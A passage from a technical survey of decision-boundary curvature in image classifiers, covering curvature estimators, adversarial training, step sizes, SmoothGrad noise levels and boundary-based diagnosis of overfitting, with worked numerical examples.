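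Paiton and colleagues tested these formulas on spheres with 2, 5 and 10 dimensions and radii of 0.1, 1 and 10. They reported the average absolute difference between the computed curvatures and the correct value, 1/r. The table compares their results for radius 1 with the errors that follow from the algebra.

| Dimensions D | Reported error, Poole and colleagues' formula | (1/D)(1/r) | Reported error, thesis formula | Error of the thesis formula as written |
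|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 72 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 | 0.8 |

The errors for Poole and colleagues' formula come from counting one eigenvalue too many. A is a D × D matrix, so it has D eigenvalues, but the sphere has only D − 1 principal curvatures. The extra eigenvalue belongs to the normal direction and is always zero because P removes that direction. On a sphere, the other D − 1 eigenvalues are exactly 1/r, so they have no error. The extra one has an error of 1/r, and averaging over all D eigenvalues gives (1/D)(1/r), which matches all nine reported values. Poole and colleagues themselves counted only D − 1 eigenvalues as principal curvatures, and with that count their formula has no error on the sphere.

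Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary near a point by a function g that gives one feature in terms of the others, then compute the curvature from the derivatives of g. This newer method gives the same curvature as the earlier one. If the axes are rotated so that the last feature lies along the normal, all the slopes of g are zero at the point, and the second derivatives of g are those of F divided by the length of the gradient, with the sign reversed. These second derivatives form the matrix A restricted to the tangent directions.

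The printed formula for the newer method also contains an error. If g_a is the slope of g in feature a, and F_na is the mixed second derivative of F in the last feature and feature a, then correct differentiation gives the terms F_nb g_a + F_na g_b. The printed expression has F_nb (g_a + g_b) instead. The sphere test cannot reveal this error because the mixed second derivatives of x·x are all zero. The error also has no effect if one first rotates the axes so that the last one lies along the normal, since the slopes of g are then zero. Paiton and colleagues suggest a change of axes for numerical stability, and if their software aligned the axes in this way, their measurements are unaffected.

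The thesis formula is wrong in general because I − ∇F ∇Fᵀ is a projection only when the gradient has length 1. Halfway up the wave, where the gradient has length 2, the formula gives eigenvalues of 70 and 0, but the true curvature is 2.5. At a crest, the gradient has length 1 and the formula works, so a test there would not reveal the error.

But the errors reported for this formula are much larger than those it produces on a sphere. Apart from rounding, all nine reported values match what a program would return if it computed ∇F ∇Fᵀ as a single number and subtracted it from every entry of the identity matrix. The most likely explanation is a coding error in the comparison. Fawzi and colleagues printed the same faulty projection in 2017, but they say they computed their curvatures with the single-direction formula, which is correct.

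In practice, it is safest to choose D − 1 perpendicular tangent directions and compute the matrix only for those. Keeping only the nonzero eigenvalues of A, as Fawzi and colleagues suggest, also discards directions in which the boundary really is flat. That would raise the apparent average curvature of a mostly flat boundary.

### Global curvature

Principal curvatures describe the boundary only at one point, so they give no information about whether another piece of the boundary is nearby. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define a global curvature that takes this into account. It has three steps:

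1. At each boundary point p, find the largest ball that touches p and lies entirely within the region of class i, and do the same for class j.
2. Keep the smaller of the two radii.
3. Take the smallest such radius over the whole boundary (strictly, the infimum), and divide one by it.

For example, suppose class i lies between two parallel planes 0.2 apart and class j lies outside them. Both planes are flat, so every principal curvature is zero. The largest ball that fits between them has radius 0.1, while a ball outside them can be arbitrarily large. The second step keeps the smaller radius, so the global curvature is 1/0.1 = 10. If the definition kept the larger radius instead, the global curvature would be zero despite the narrow gap.

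Geometers call the smallest radius in this definition the reach of the surface. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) proves that either a sharp bend or a bottleneck determines the reach. A bottleneck is a pair of points on the surface where the line between them is perpendicular to the surface at both ends. *The bottleneck degree of algebraic varieties* (2019) states the result as a formula in which the reach is the smallest radius of curvature or half the width of the narrowest bottleneck, whichever is smaller. Global curvature is therefore the sharpest local curvature or two divided by that width, whichever is larger.

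The wavy example has no bottleneck, so its crests and troughs set the global curvature at 40. Two separate spheres of radius 1 have a global curvature of 1 if the gap between them is at least 2. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, the global curvature rises to 10, although neither sphere has changed shape. A high global curvature can therefore come from a sharp bend or a narrow gap, and the value alone is not enough to tell which.

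Global curvature is hard to measure. Finding a sharp bend or narrow gap in the boundary gives a lower bound, but no sample of points can rule out a sharper bend or narrower gap elsewhere. The definition also assumes a smooth boundary. At a corner of a ReLU network's boundary, no ball, however small, can touch the corner from inside the narrower side, so the global curvature is infinite.

Fawzi and colleagues introduced the measure in 2016 to calculate how much random noise a classifier can tolerate. With a flat boundary, the distance to it in a random direction is typically of the order of √D times the shortest distance. For a CIFAR-10 picture, D is 3,072, so the factor is about 55. They prove that a similar relation holds for curved boundaries if the global curvature is small enough. For a single random direction, the global curvature times the boundary distance must be at most 0.2/D, and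 a further constant makes this condition stricter. With a boundary distance of 0.1, every ball would need a radius of at least 1,536. The range of valid pictures is only about 55 from corner to corner, so any two pieces of boundary facing each other inside it would violate the condition.

Real image classifiers are unlikely to meet this condition, but Fawzi and colleagues found that the predicted distances were accurate for several trained networks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a rare sharp bend or narrow gap can make the global curvature large while having little effect on a typical random direction.

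### A measure based on random walks

Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021), in *Heating Up Decision Boundaries*, measure the shape of the boundary without any derivatives. They start many random walks at an input and count the share ψ that enter the region of another class within a fixed time. They also draw a ball round the input, with a radius equal to the distance a walk covers on average, and estimate the share μ of the ball's volume that belongs to other classes. Their measure is

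τ = ψ^(D/(D−2)) / μ

With thousands of features the exponent is almost 1, so τ is nearly the ratio of ψ to μ. For a flat boundary this ratio is close to 2, because a walk that has touched the boundary is equally likely to finish on either side. Twice as many walks therefore touch the boundary as finish beyond it, and the share that finish beyond it is about μ, the share of the ball's volume there. A thin spike of another class has a lot of surface but very little volume, so many walks hit it relative to its volume and τ becomes very large.

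The method needs only the model's predictions, so it works for ReLU networks. It can also distinguish boundaries that are equally far from an input, such as a plane at distance d and a cylinder of radius d around the input. Georgiev and colleagues prove that, for a fixed boundary distance, larger values of τ imply larger curvature. But τ is a single number, so it cannot show in which directions the boundary bends.

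### Curved directions that many images share

In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues measured the decision boundary's principal curvatures for two small image networks, LeNet and NiN, at the points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most curvatures were close to zero. A few directions had clearly positive or negative curvature, and the curvature was negative on balance.

Part of that imbalance may come from where they measured. At a nearest boundary point, positive curvatures cannot exceed 1/d, while negative ones have no limit. A boundary that bends equally in both directions overall could therefore look negatively curved in a sample of nearest points.

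They then tested whether the strongly curved directions differ from one image to the next. They computed a set of common directions from the principal directions at boundary points near 100 training images. The boundary was much more curved along the leading common directions than along random ones at boundary points near 1,000 other images. Random noise restricted to the first 200 common directions also changed the predictions far more often than noise perpendicular to them.

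The shortest class-changing perturbations tended to lie in the same set of directions. On average, the component of such a perturbation within the 200 directions had 0.64 of its full length for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN. The fraction was 0.25 for random noise, as expected for 200 dimensions out of 3,072, and only about 0.1 for the difference between two random images. These networks were therefore sensitive to changes along directions that account for little of the variation between natural images.

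*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses shared curvature to explain universal perturbations, which are single changes that alter the predicted class of most images. If the boundary curves around many inputs along the same direction, a step in that direction will cross it for many of them. The paper proves that small universal perturbations exist when the boundary has enough positive curvature along most directions of a shared subspace, assuming that a quadratic function describes the boundary well enough near each input.

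To test this on LeNet, they averaged the projected Hessians at boundary points near 100 training images and kept the directions with the largest positive eigenvalues. Random vectors drawn from a small set of these directions changed the predictions for nearly 85 percent of validation images. These vectors were a fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to change most predictions. Vectors drawn from the main directions of the boundary normals changed fewer predictions, so the curvature provided information that the normals did not.

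This fits the mostly negative curvature that Fawzi and colleagues found, because curvature can be strongly positive along a few shared directions while the average over thousands of directions is negative. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not divide their projected Hessians by the length of the gradient, so their values show the sign of the curvature but cannot be read as one over a radius, and points with long gradients had more influence on the average.

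Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, extended the approach to one target class at a time. Moving images in either direction along the most positively curved direction raised the target class's score until it overtook the others. Moving them along the most negatively curved direction pushed them out of the class, and moving them along flat directions had little effect. Jetley and colleagues conclude that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify, so suppressing those directions would reduce accuracy.

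They show directly that the directions affect predictions, but their evidence linking those directions to boundary curvature is weaker, because they averaged the full Hessian of the score difference without projecting it onto the tangent directions. A large eigenvalue of the full Hessian can come entirely from changes across the boundary, as it does when F = h(w·x). Principal directions are also defined at a particular boundary point, and a principal direction at one point may not even be tangent to the boundary at another. An average over many points therefore describes a shared tendency rather than the principal directions at any one point.

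### What adversarial training changes

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 test images, using ten search directions per image. They compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, both with ELU activations. Every boundary point they measured had both positive and negative principal curvatures, meaning the boundary curved toward the input in some directions and away from it in others.

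The mean curvature, the average of all the principal curvatures at a point, can be misleading. Positive and negative values cancel, so the mean can be zero for either a flat boundary or a saddle that bends steeply in opposite directions. The mean can also be small when the boundary bends sharply in only a few directions. If 10 of the 3,071 principal curvatures were 5 and the rest were zero, the mean would be 0.016.

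The same arithmetic explains why random directions make a boundary look flat, since the expected curvature along a random tangent direction equals the mean. Paiton and colleagues compared subspaces spanned by random vectors with subspaces spanned by the short class-changing directions their search found. They restricted the shape operator to each subspace and computed its eigenvalues. The curvatures were notably larger in the subspaces from the search. So a random slice that looks flat is poor evidence that the boundary is flat in the directions most important for changing the prediction.

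Mean curvature was also higher at boundary points between a test image and a class-changing version of it than at boundary points between two test images. Near the original images, the standard network's mean curvature tended to be negative, as in the earlier results for LeNet and NiN.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both locations, though the difference was smaller in random subspaces. The greater distance to the boundary may account for some of the flattening. If the nearest boundary point moves from 0.1 to 0.5 away, the largest possible positive curvature there falls from 10 to 2. This limit cannot explain the whole effect, because the boundary was also flatter between pairs of test images, where the limit does not apply. Multiplying each curvature by the boundary distance would make the comparison fairer, because the product measures how much the boundary bends relative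 to its distance from the input.

Paiton and colleagues found that the training method influenced curvature more than architecture or test accuracy did. The curvature profiles of the larger WideResNet-70 were mostly consistent with those of the ResNet-50, and networks trained on MNIST from five random starting points also gave consistent results. The evidence on architecture is limited, however, because both CIFAR-10 architectures are residual networks, and the curvature comparison for the larger one used only ten images and eight search directions.

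Georgiev and colleagues reached a more qualified conclusion about whether adversarial training flattens the boundary. They studied 1,000 test points for each of several networks, including a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, and sized the ball around each point so that other classes filled 1 percent of it. After adversarial training, a measure based on volumes and distances moved towards its value for a flat boundary. But τ did not settle at its value for a flat boundary, which they interpret as evidence that small wiggles and pockets remain. Values of τ above 10, which suggest thin spikes, made up 1.3 percent of the results after ordinary training and 2.1 percent after adversarial training.

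The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because they describe the boundary at different scales. With 3,072 features and a flat boundary, a ball centered on the input in which other classes fill 1 percent of the volume has a radius about 24 times the input's distance to the boundary. The random walks therefore sample the boundary far beyond the nearest point, while principal curvatures describe it only very close to one point. Adversarial training could flatten the boundary near an input and still leave it irregular farther away.

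## Choosing the perturbation size

Measured curvature and smoothed attributions both depend on how far one moves the input. For curvature, the perturbation size is the step h between the points where one evaluates the model. For SmoothGrad, it is the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to each feature.

### The step in a curvature estimate

If a network is smooth, software can differentiate its gradient a second time and return the product Hv without any step. A step becomes necessary if the network has kinks or if only its scores are available. The usual estimate of vᵀHv is then the second difference:

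(F(x + hv) − 2F(x) + F(x − hv)) / h²

Dividing this by the length of the gradient gives the curvature along v, up to its sign.

At a crest of the wavy example, F = x2 − 0.1 sin(20 x1), the gradient has length 1 and the correct answer is 40. The table compares the estimate in exact arithmetic with the rounding error to expect in single precision, the default number format in most neural network software.

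| Step h | Estimate in exact arithmetic | Approximate rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 40.0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 40.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 39.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 36.8 | below 0.001 |
| 0.157 | 16.2 | below 0.001 |
| 0.314 | 0 | below 0.001 |

Large steps fail because they span too much of the wave. At h = 0.157, the two outer points are at the neighbouring troughs. At h = 0.314, they are at the next crests, where F has the same value as at the centre, so the estimated curvature is zero even though the boundary is sharply curved.

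Small steps fail because of rounding. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so a value near 1 is off by roughly 10⁻⁷, and dividing by h² increases the error to 10⁻⁷/h². The error from stepping over the wave is about 1,333h² when h is small. The two errors are equal near h = 0.003, where each is about 0.01. In double precision, the best step is smaller, about 0.00002.

A real classifier usually needs a larger step than this. If its logits are around 10, their rounding errors are ten times larger, and subtracting two nearly equal logits at the boundary does not remove those errors. Some software runs networks in bfloat16, a shorter format with a relative error of up to about 0.004. At h = 0.01, an error of 0.004 in F could change the estimate by 40, which is as large as the curvature.

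If gradients are available, it is better to subtract those:

v · (∇F(x + hv) − ∇F(x − hv)) / 2h

The rounding error now grows only as 10⁻⁷/h, so at h = 0.001 it is about 0.0001 instead of 0.1. This formula is also inaccurate for large steps. At the crest it gives 39.7 for h = 0.01 but already zero for h = 0.157, where the second difference gives 16.2. Comparing the two results is an easy check, because a large disagreement means that h is too big or that rounding error dominates.

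### Kinks have no curvature to converge to

For a ReLU network, making the step smaller does not make the curvature estimate reliable, because the decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. If the normal turns by θ radians at a kink, two points on opposite sides of it, a distance h apart, give an estimated curvature of θ/h. A kink of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) gives an estimate of 10 at h = 0.01, 100 at h = 0.001 and 1,000 at h = 0.0001. If both points are on the same flat piece, the estimate is zero.

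A larger step can still give a meaningful curvature estimate. Suppose a ReLU network approximates a circular boundary of radius 1 with a polygon of 100 equal sides. Each side is about 0.063 long, and the normal turns by 0.063 radians at each corner. With a step of 0.001 along the boundary, the estimate is 63 if the step crosses a corner and zero otherwise. A step of 0.5 crosses seven or eight corners and gives 0.88 or 1.01, close to the circle's curvature of 1.

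Averaging over many boundary points hides this dependence on h. Halving a short step doubles the estimate where the step crosses a corner, but halves the share of positions from which it crosses one. So the polygon's average is 1 at every step size, but its median is zero at small ones. If the kinks alternate in direction, as in a zigzag, their turns also cancel over long steps. A curvature for a ReLU network should therefore be reported with the step size, and preferably with the spread of values as well as the mean.

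### Smooth activations change the model

One way to avoid kinks is to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth function with a sharpness β:

softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(βz)) / β

As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) prove in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that the principal curvatures of a softplus network's level surfaces are at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, as long as the gradient does not become too short. Lowering β therefore lowers the limit on how sharply the surfaces can bend.

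But the measured curvature then depends on β instead of h. Take a boundary with one kink, x2 = 0.1 relu(x1). The second derivative of softplus at zero is β/4, so replacing relu with softplus gives a curvature of about 0.025β at the kink, which is 0.25 for β = 10 and 25 for β = 1,000. A difference estimate on the original boundary with a step of h = 4/β gives the same values.

Replacing ReLU with softplus also moves the boundary. Softplus is greater than ReLU everywhere, by log(2)/β at z = 0. With β = 1, the boundary in this example rises by 0.069 at the kink, so the input (0, 0.05) changes class. A measurement on the softplus network therefore describes a different classifier from the original.

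How large β must be depends on the network. For most architectures, Dombrowski and colleagues raised β from 10 to 100 while searching for altered images, then tested the results on the original ReLU network. For DenseNet-121, they raised it from 30 to 300, because at smaller values the softplus gradient maps no longer resembled the ReLU maps. Training a network with smooth activations, as Paiton and colleagues did with ELU, avoids any mismatch between the trained and measured networks, but the ELU network's curvatures may differ from those of a ReLU network trained on the same data.

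### What noise does to a gradient

Averaging the score over noisy inputs and then differentiating gives the same result as averaging the gradients, so with unlimited samples SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a smoothed score:

S̃(x) = average of S(x + ε) over the noise ε

Averaging over noise shrinks a ripple such as sin(ωx), because the noise shifts the wave by random amounts and crests partly cancel troughs. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average is the same ripple multiplied by exp(−ω²σ²/2). Shorter waves, which have larger ω, therefore cancel at lower noise levels.

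The ripple in the wavy example has frequency 20. Another model might contain both this ripple and a real, broader effect of x1 with frequency 2. The table shows how much of each would remain after smoothing, along with the wavy example's smoothed gradient at x1 = 0.

| Noise level σ | Ripple kept (frequency 20) | Broad effect kept (frequency 2) | Smoothed gradient at x1 = 0 | Angle from the true normal (0, 1) |
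|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | (−2.00, 1) | 63° |
| 0.02 | 92% | 100% | (−1.85, 1) | 62° |
| 0.05 | 61% | 99.5% | (−1.21, 1) | 50° |
| 0.1 | 14% | 98% | (−0.27, 1) | 15° |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 92% | (0.00, 1) | 0° |
| 1 | 0% | 14% | (0.00, 1) | 0° |

A noise level of σ = 0.2 removes the ripple and keeps most of the broad effect because their frequencies differ by a factor of ten. If the real effect had frequency 10 instead, σ = 0.1 would keep only 61 percent of it while leaving 14 percent of the ripple, and no noise level would separate them cleanly.

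The ranking of the two features also depends on σ, with x1 receiving the larger attribution below σ = 0.059 and x2 above it. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains such reversals by treating the method as a filter. Differentiation multiplies a ripple's height by its frequency, which favours high-frequency ripples, while averaging over noise suppresses them. For ripples of equal height, the combined factor ω exp(−ω²σ²/2) is largest at ω = 1/σ, so choosing σ = 0.1 gives the most weight to frequencies near 10.

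They recommend squaring each gradient before averaging, and they derive a similar filter for the result. The wavy example shows that this derivation is wrong in general. At x1 = 0, the average squared derivative for x1 is 4 without noise, 3.45 at σ = 0.02 and 2.00 at σ = 0.1, and it stays at 2 as σ grows further. Under their formula, the ripple's contribution would shrink towards zero. The error comes from replacing an average of squared gradients with the square of a smoothed gradient, summed over all positions. Smoothing before squaring lets positive and negative slopes cancel, which cannot happen if they are squared first. The squared version therefore gives x1 a larger score than x2 at every noise level.

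The number of noisy copies matters too. At σ = 0.1 in the wavy example, the x1 derivative varies between copies with a standard deviation of 1.39, so an average over 50 copies has a standard error of about 0.20, nearly as large as the true value of 0.27. The angle from the normal could easily come out at 4 or 25 degrees instead of 15. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 4,800 copies. Mehrpanah and colleagues sampled until further copies changed the estimates very little, which took an average of 256 copies per image.

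### How softplus resembles noise

Softplus and input noise both smooth the kink in a ReLU, and for a single unit the two are nearly equivalent. A unit that computes relu(z), with z = w·x, has slope w when z is positive and zero otherwise. With noise added to x, the average slope is w times the probability that the noisy z is positive, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases. The slope of softplus is w times 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

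Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two curves are identical if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution, which is close to a normal one. In terms of normal noise on the input, the match is

σ ≈ log(2) √(2π) / (β‖w‖) ≈ 1.74 / (β‖w‖)

This quantity is a standard deviation, although the paper calls it a variance. For a weight vector of length 1, β = 10 corresponds to σ = 0.17 and β = 100 to σ = 0.017.

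The theorem covers only a network with one such unit. Even in a single layer, units whose weight vectors differ in length would need different noise levels. With β = 10, a unit with a weight vector of length 1 matches σ = 0.17, and one with length 10 matches σ = 0.017. In deeper networks, noise in the input also affects many units at once, so their errors are related, while softplus smooths each unit separately.

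In experiments on deeper networks, softplus and SmoothGrad gave visually similar maps that were much less noisy than the plain gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of around 1 worked well. Softplus needs only one forward and backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for every noisy copy. But nobody has proved a conversion between β and σ for deep networks, so a study that uses softplus should report β instead of an equivalent noise level.

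### Noise in thousands of dimensions

Adding independent noise of σ = 0.1 to each of the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 picture changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5. That is about 22 times the distance of 0.25 within which Paiton and colleagues' standard network almost always had a boundary.

However, the noise is spread over thousands of perpendicular directions, so it moves the input by only about 0.1 along any one of them, including the boundary normal. If the boundary is flat and 0.25 away, just 0.6 percent of noisy copies cross it. σ is therefore the number to compare with the boundary distance, not the length of the noise.

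The same geometry explains the factor of √D between random and shortest distances in the 2016 work of Fawzi and colleagues. Along a unit direction v, a flat boundary at distance d is d/|v·n| away, where n is the normal, and for a random direction |v·n| is typically around 1/√D. If one may instead choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the distance falls to about

√(D/m) × d

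With d = 0.25 and D = 3,072, this gives a distance of about 14 along a single random direction, but only 2.5 within a random subspace of 31 dimensions, or 1 percent of the total. The nearest class change in that subspace is therefore only ten times as far away as the nearest one overall.

They tested this formula on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each. For subspaces with 1 percent of the dimensions, the measured distances averaged 1.10 times the prediction for a small CIFAR-10 network and 1.04 times for VGG-19, a large ImageNet network. These averages do not cover single random directions, where the distance varies far more. For one direction and a linear classifier, the proved range with their parameter δ set to 0.05 is about 0.3 to 33 times √D × d.

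Curvature can make the comparison between σ and d misleading, because small effects add up over many directions. Noise along a direction with curvature κ shifts the boundary by about κσ²/2 on average. Suppose that 10 of the 3,071 principal curvatures are −5 and the rest are zero. At σ = 0.1, these ten move the boundary away by 10 × 5 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.25, which doubles the distance if d = 0.25. The mean curvature would hardly reflect this shift, because nearly all the directions are flat.

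### Published rules for the noise level

The simplest rules set σ to a fixed fraction of the input range. Mehrpanah and colleagues give the original SmoothGrad setting as 0.1 times the difference between the largest and smallest values in the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which applies SmoothGrad to maps of how training images influence a prediction, uses 5 to 20 percent of the range and about 50 samples. The paper bases this choice on the original recommendations and on how the maps look.

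That range of percentages is wide enough to change the attribution. In the wavy example, the inputs run from −1 to 1, so the rule allows any σ from 0.1 to 0.4. An effect with frequency 5 would keep 88 percent of its strength at σ = 0.1 but only 14 percent at σ = 0.4.

The effect of a fixed fraction also depends on the dataset. For standard networks, Wang and colleagues found average boundary distances of 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and 0.548 on ImageNet. With σ = 0.1, about 12 percent of noisy copies would cross a flat boundary at the CIFAR-10 distance and practically none would at the ImageNet distance, so the same setting mixes gradients from both sides of the boundary only on CIFAR-10.

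Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the noise level σ at which σ^(5/2) times the model's average squared gradient is largest. They interpret this as the best match between the frequencies the noise lets through and those in the model, but that interpretation relies on the faulty formula for squared gradients. In the wavy example with additive noise, the average squared gradient levels off as σ increases, so the product keeps growing and the rule can't select a value. A peak can occur only if the average squared gradient eventually shrinks faster than σ^(−5/2).

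Mehrpanah and colleagues also need an upper limit for the search. As noise increased, the probabilities of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at first spread more evenly over the classes, as one would expect, but then became more concentrated again. On Food101, a collection of food photographs, the spread levelled off. They set the limit just before this change and express their noise levels as fractions of it, so a reported σ of 0.5 means half the limit, not half the pixel range.

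They tested the rule by deleting pixels in order of attribution and measuring how quickly the class score fell, and by inserting pixels in the same order. The adapted noise level helped on Food101. On ImageNet, however, it worsened the deletion score from 0.157 with the old 10 percent setting to 0.187 (lower is better). As an alternative, they average the squared maps over all noise levels up to the limit. This removes the need to choose one σ but hides any differences between the maps at different noise levels.

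Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, test noise levels more systematically, though for a different method. Their variant of Integrated Gradients starts from broad noise and gradually narrows it to a small final level, σ, around the image. On a ResNet-50, they try six fixed values of σ and a rule that picks the largest σ at which the average target logit stays above 95 percent of its original value.

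| Final σ | Insertion minus deletion | Match with signed score changes | Attribution inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 0.124 | 0.035 | 0.537 |
| 0.0625 | 0.194 | 0.070 | 0.576 |
| 0.125 | 0.217 | 0.075 | 0.585 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.080 | 0.596 |
| 0.5 | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.606 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.054 | 0.597 |
| Chosen per image | 0.219 | 0.067 | 0.609 |

Higher is better in every column. The measure in the first column is based on ranking pixels by positive attribution, and the one in the second compares the summed attributions of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them. The scores change little between 0.25 and 0.5, so a modest error in σ would do little harm. The rule that adapts to each image did no better than a fixed 0.25 on the first two measures. Murphy and Shrestha used the same 1,000 images to compare noise levels and to compare their method with others,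 which slightly favours their method. However, 0.25 also worked well on a second architecture.

Their σ of 0.25 is in normalised units. Standard ImageNet preprocessing divides pixel values by about 0.225, so this σ is only about 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 0.25 in code that doesn't normalise pixels would add more than four times as much noise.

The 95 percent rule has two weaknesses. First, adding the same constant to every logit changes how far a logit may fall, even though it changes no predictions. A logit of 10 may fall by 0.5, but if 100 is added to every logit, the same logit may fall by 5.5. Using the score difference instead would fix this. Second, the gradient can change even when the score is stable. At the input (0, 1) in the wavy example, the average of F is 1 at every noise level, while the x1 part of the gradient goes from −2 to zero.

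### Smoothing explains a substitute model

The smoothed score S̃ defines a different model, which can predict a different class from the original. In the wavy example, the input (π/40, 0.05) is just below a crest, so F is −0.05 and the original model predicts class 2. At σ = 0.1, the smoothed score difference is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.135, or about 0.036, so the smoothed model predicts class 1. SmoothGrad explains this second model. Its prediction is correct here, because the true class depends only on whether x2 is positive. But someone investigating why the original model made a mistake needs to know about the ripple, which smoothing removed.

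Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues make this argument for attribution methods in general in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025). They define the explanation gap as the squared length of the difference between the original model's gradient and the substitute's, summed over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero. In the wavy example, the squared difference averages about 1.5 at σ = 0.1, half the average squared gradient of 3. At σ = 0.02, it averages about 0.01.

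For many methods, nobody can write down the substitute model, so the paper uses a proxy for the gap: the change in a map's average spatial frequency from that of the plain gradient map. This frequency is high for grainy maps and low for smooth ones. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, in the paper's units. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

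| Network | Frequency of the plain gradient | Change with SmoothGrad | Change with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Softplus network (β = 0.9), Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.017 | 0.130 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.001 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad changed the maps of the ReLU network much more than those of the softplus network, whose plain gradients were already smooth. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that a smoother network can have simple maps without a gap. This is true of the softplus network's own maps, but those maps do not explain the ReLU network it replaces. Mehrpanah and colleagues also stopped training each network at a set validation accuracy to keep the comparison fair, so these results do not show how much accuracy a fully trained network would lose by being smoother.

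With the indirect measure, a large change in frequency shows that the method has altered the map, but a small change does not show that the map is faithful, because very different maps can have the same average frequency. For example, shifting a map sideways, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, assigns importance to the wrong pixels but leaves the map's frequencies unchanged.

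The purpose of the attribution determines whether the gap is a fault. A smoothed map is misleading if a reader takes it for the model's response at the input itself, or if nobody states the size of the neighbourhood it averages over.

### A procedure for setting and reporting the size

No published rule works for every model, but the following procedure shows how much a result depends on the choice:

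1. State the norm and the input scale. For 3,072 features, noise of σ = 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5, and its largest change to a single feature is typically about 0.36.
2. Search for the nearest boundary point and express h or σ as a multiple of that distance, using the ℓ2 norm.
3. Repeat the measurement over a wide range of sizes, roughly doubling the size each time.
4. Look for a plateau, a range of sizes over which the result hardly changes.
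5. Report the whole sweep, and mark the size behind any single number or map.

The second step makes results comparable between models. Fawzi and colleagues also divided both axes by the distance to the boundary when they plotted cross-sections of decision boundaries, because their theory depends on curvature multiplied by that distance. But the boundary distance is only a reference point for the sweep. In the wavy example, the input (0, 1) is 0.90 from the boundary, but the ripple's effect on the gradient disappears at a σ of about 0.2.

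In a sweep over SmoothGrad noise levels, using the same random draws at every level, scaled by σ, makes the results less erratic. Repeating the sweep with new draws then shows whether the remaining changes exceed the sampling error.

A sweep can have more than one plateau. At (0, 1), the smoothed gradient stays within a degree of its original direction up to about σ = 0.01. It then turns by 63 degrees and stays fixed from about σ = 0.2 onwards. The plateau at small σ describes the model's response at that input, and the plateau at large σ describes the trend across the ripples. The right σ depends on which of these the reader wants to know, and smoothness alone is not a reason to prefer the larger one.

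The report should also include the number of samples, the output differentiated, and whether the code added noise to the image or mixed the two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a similar case for reporting, since the perturbation distribution partly defines an attribution. For sweeps over many inputs, the spread is as important as the average. Jetley and colleagues plotted the median class score against the distance moved along a curved direction, with the 30th and 70th percentiles, which show how consistently images respond at each size.

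Sometimes the curvature estimate does not plateau as h shrinks. At an isolated ReLU kink, it keeps rising, so the angle of the kink is more useful to report than any curvature.

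## Judging overfitting and underfitting from the boundary

Textbooks often draw an overfitted model's boundary as a line that winds between individual training points, and an underfitted model's as a line too straight to separate the classes. *The algebra and the geometry aspect of Deep learning* (2025) formalizes this picture by describing boundaries with polynomial equations. It attributes overfitting to a boundary whose degree is too high or shape too intricate, and defines a good boundary as the one of lowest degree that correctly classifies a required share of the dataset.

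If this held in general, one could diagnose a model by measuring its boundary, without any held-out data (labelled examples kept out of training). The diagnosis rests on three assumptions:

1. Fitting wrong labels forces the boundary to bend.
2. The measurement can detect bends of that size.
3. Among models that fit the training data, those with fewer or gentler bends make fewer errors on new data.

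### Where the assumptions can fail

With two features, wrong labels usually force the boundary to bend, because it has to curve around any wrongly labelled point that is surrounded by correctly labelled ones. With many features, the boundary may be able to stay flat. With D features, a flat boundary can separate D + 1 points under any assignment of two labels, as long as the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). Colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels have 3,072 features, so a two-class model trained on up to 3,073 of them could fit completely random labels with a flat boundary.

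Measurements can also miss real bends, as happened in the wavy example, F = x2 − 0.1 sin(20 x1), when the step spanned a whole wave.

Even a correct curvature value does not determine the error. The wavy model misclassifies about 3 percent of inputs. If the wave were a hundredth as high and ten times as frequent, its peak curvature would still be 40, but the error would be only 0.03 percent. A straight boundary at x2 = 0.5 has no curvature but misclassifies 25 percent. If the wave were the true boundary, the wavy model would make no errors and the straight line x2 = 0 would underfit.

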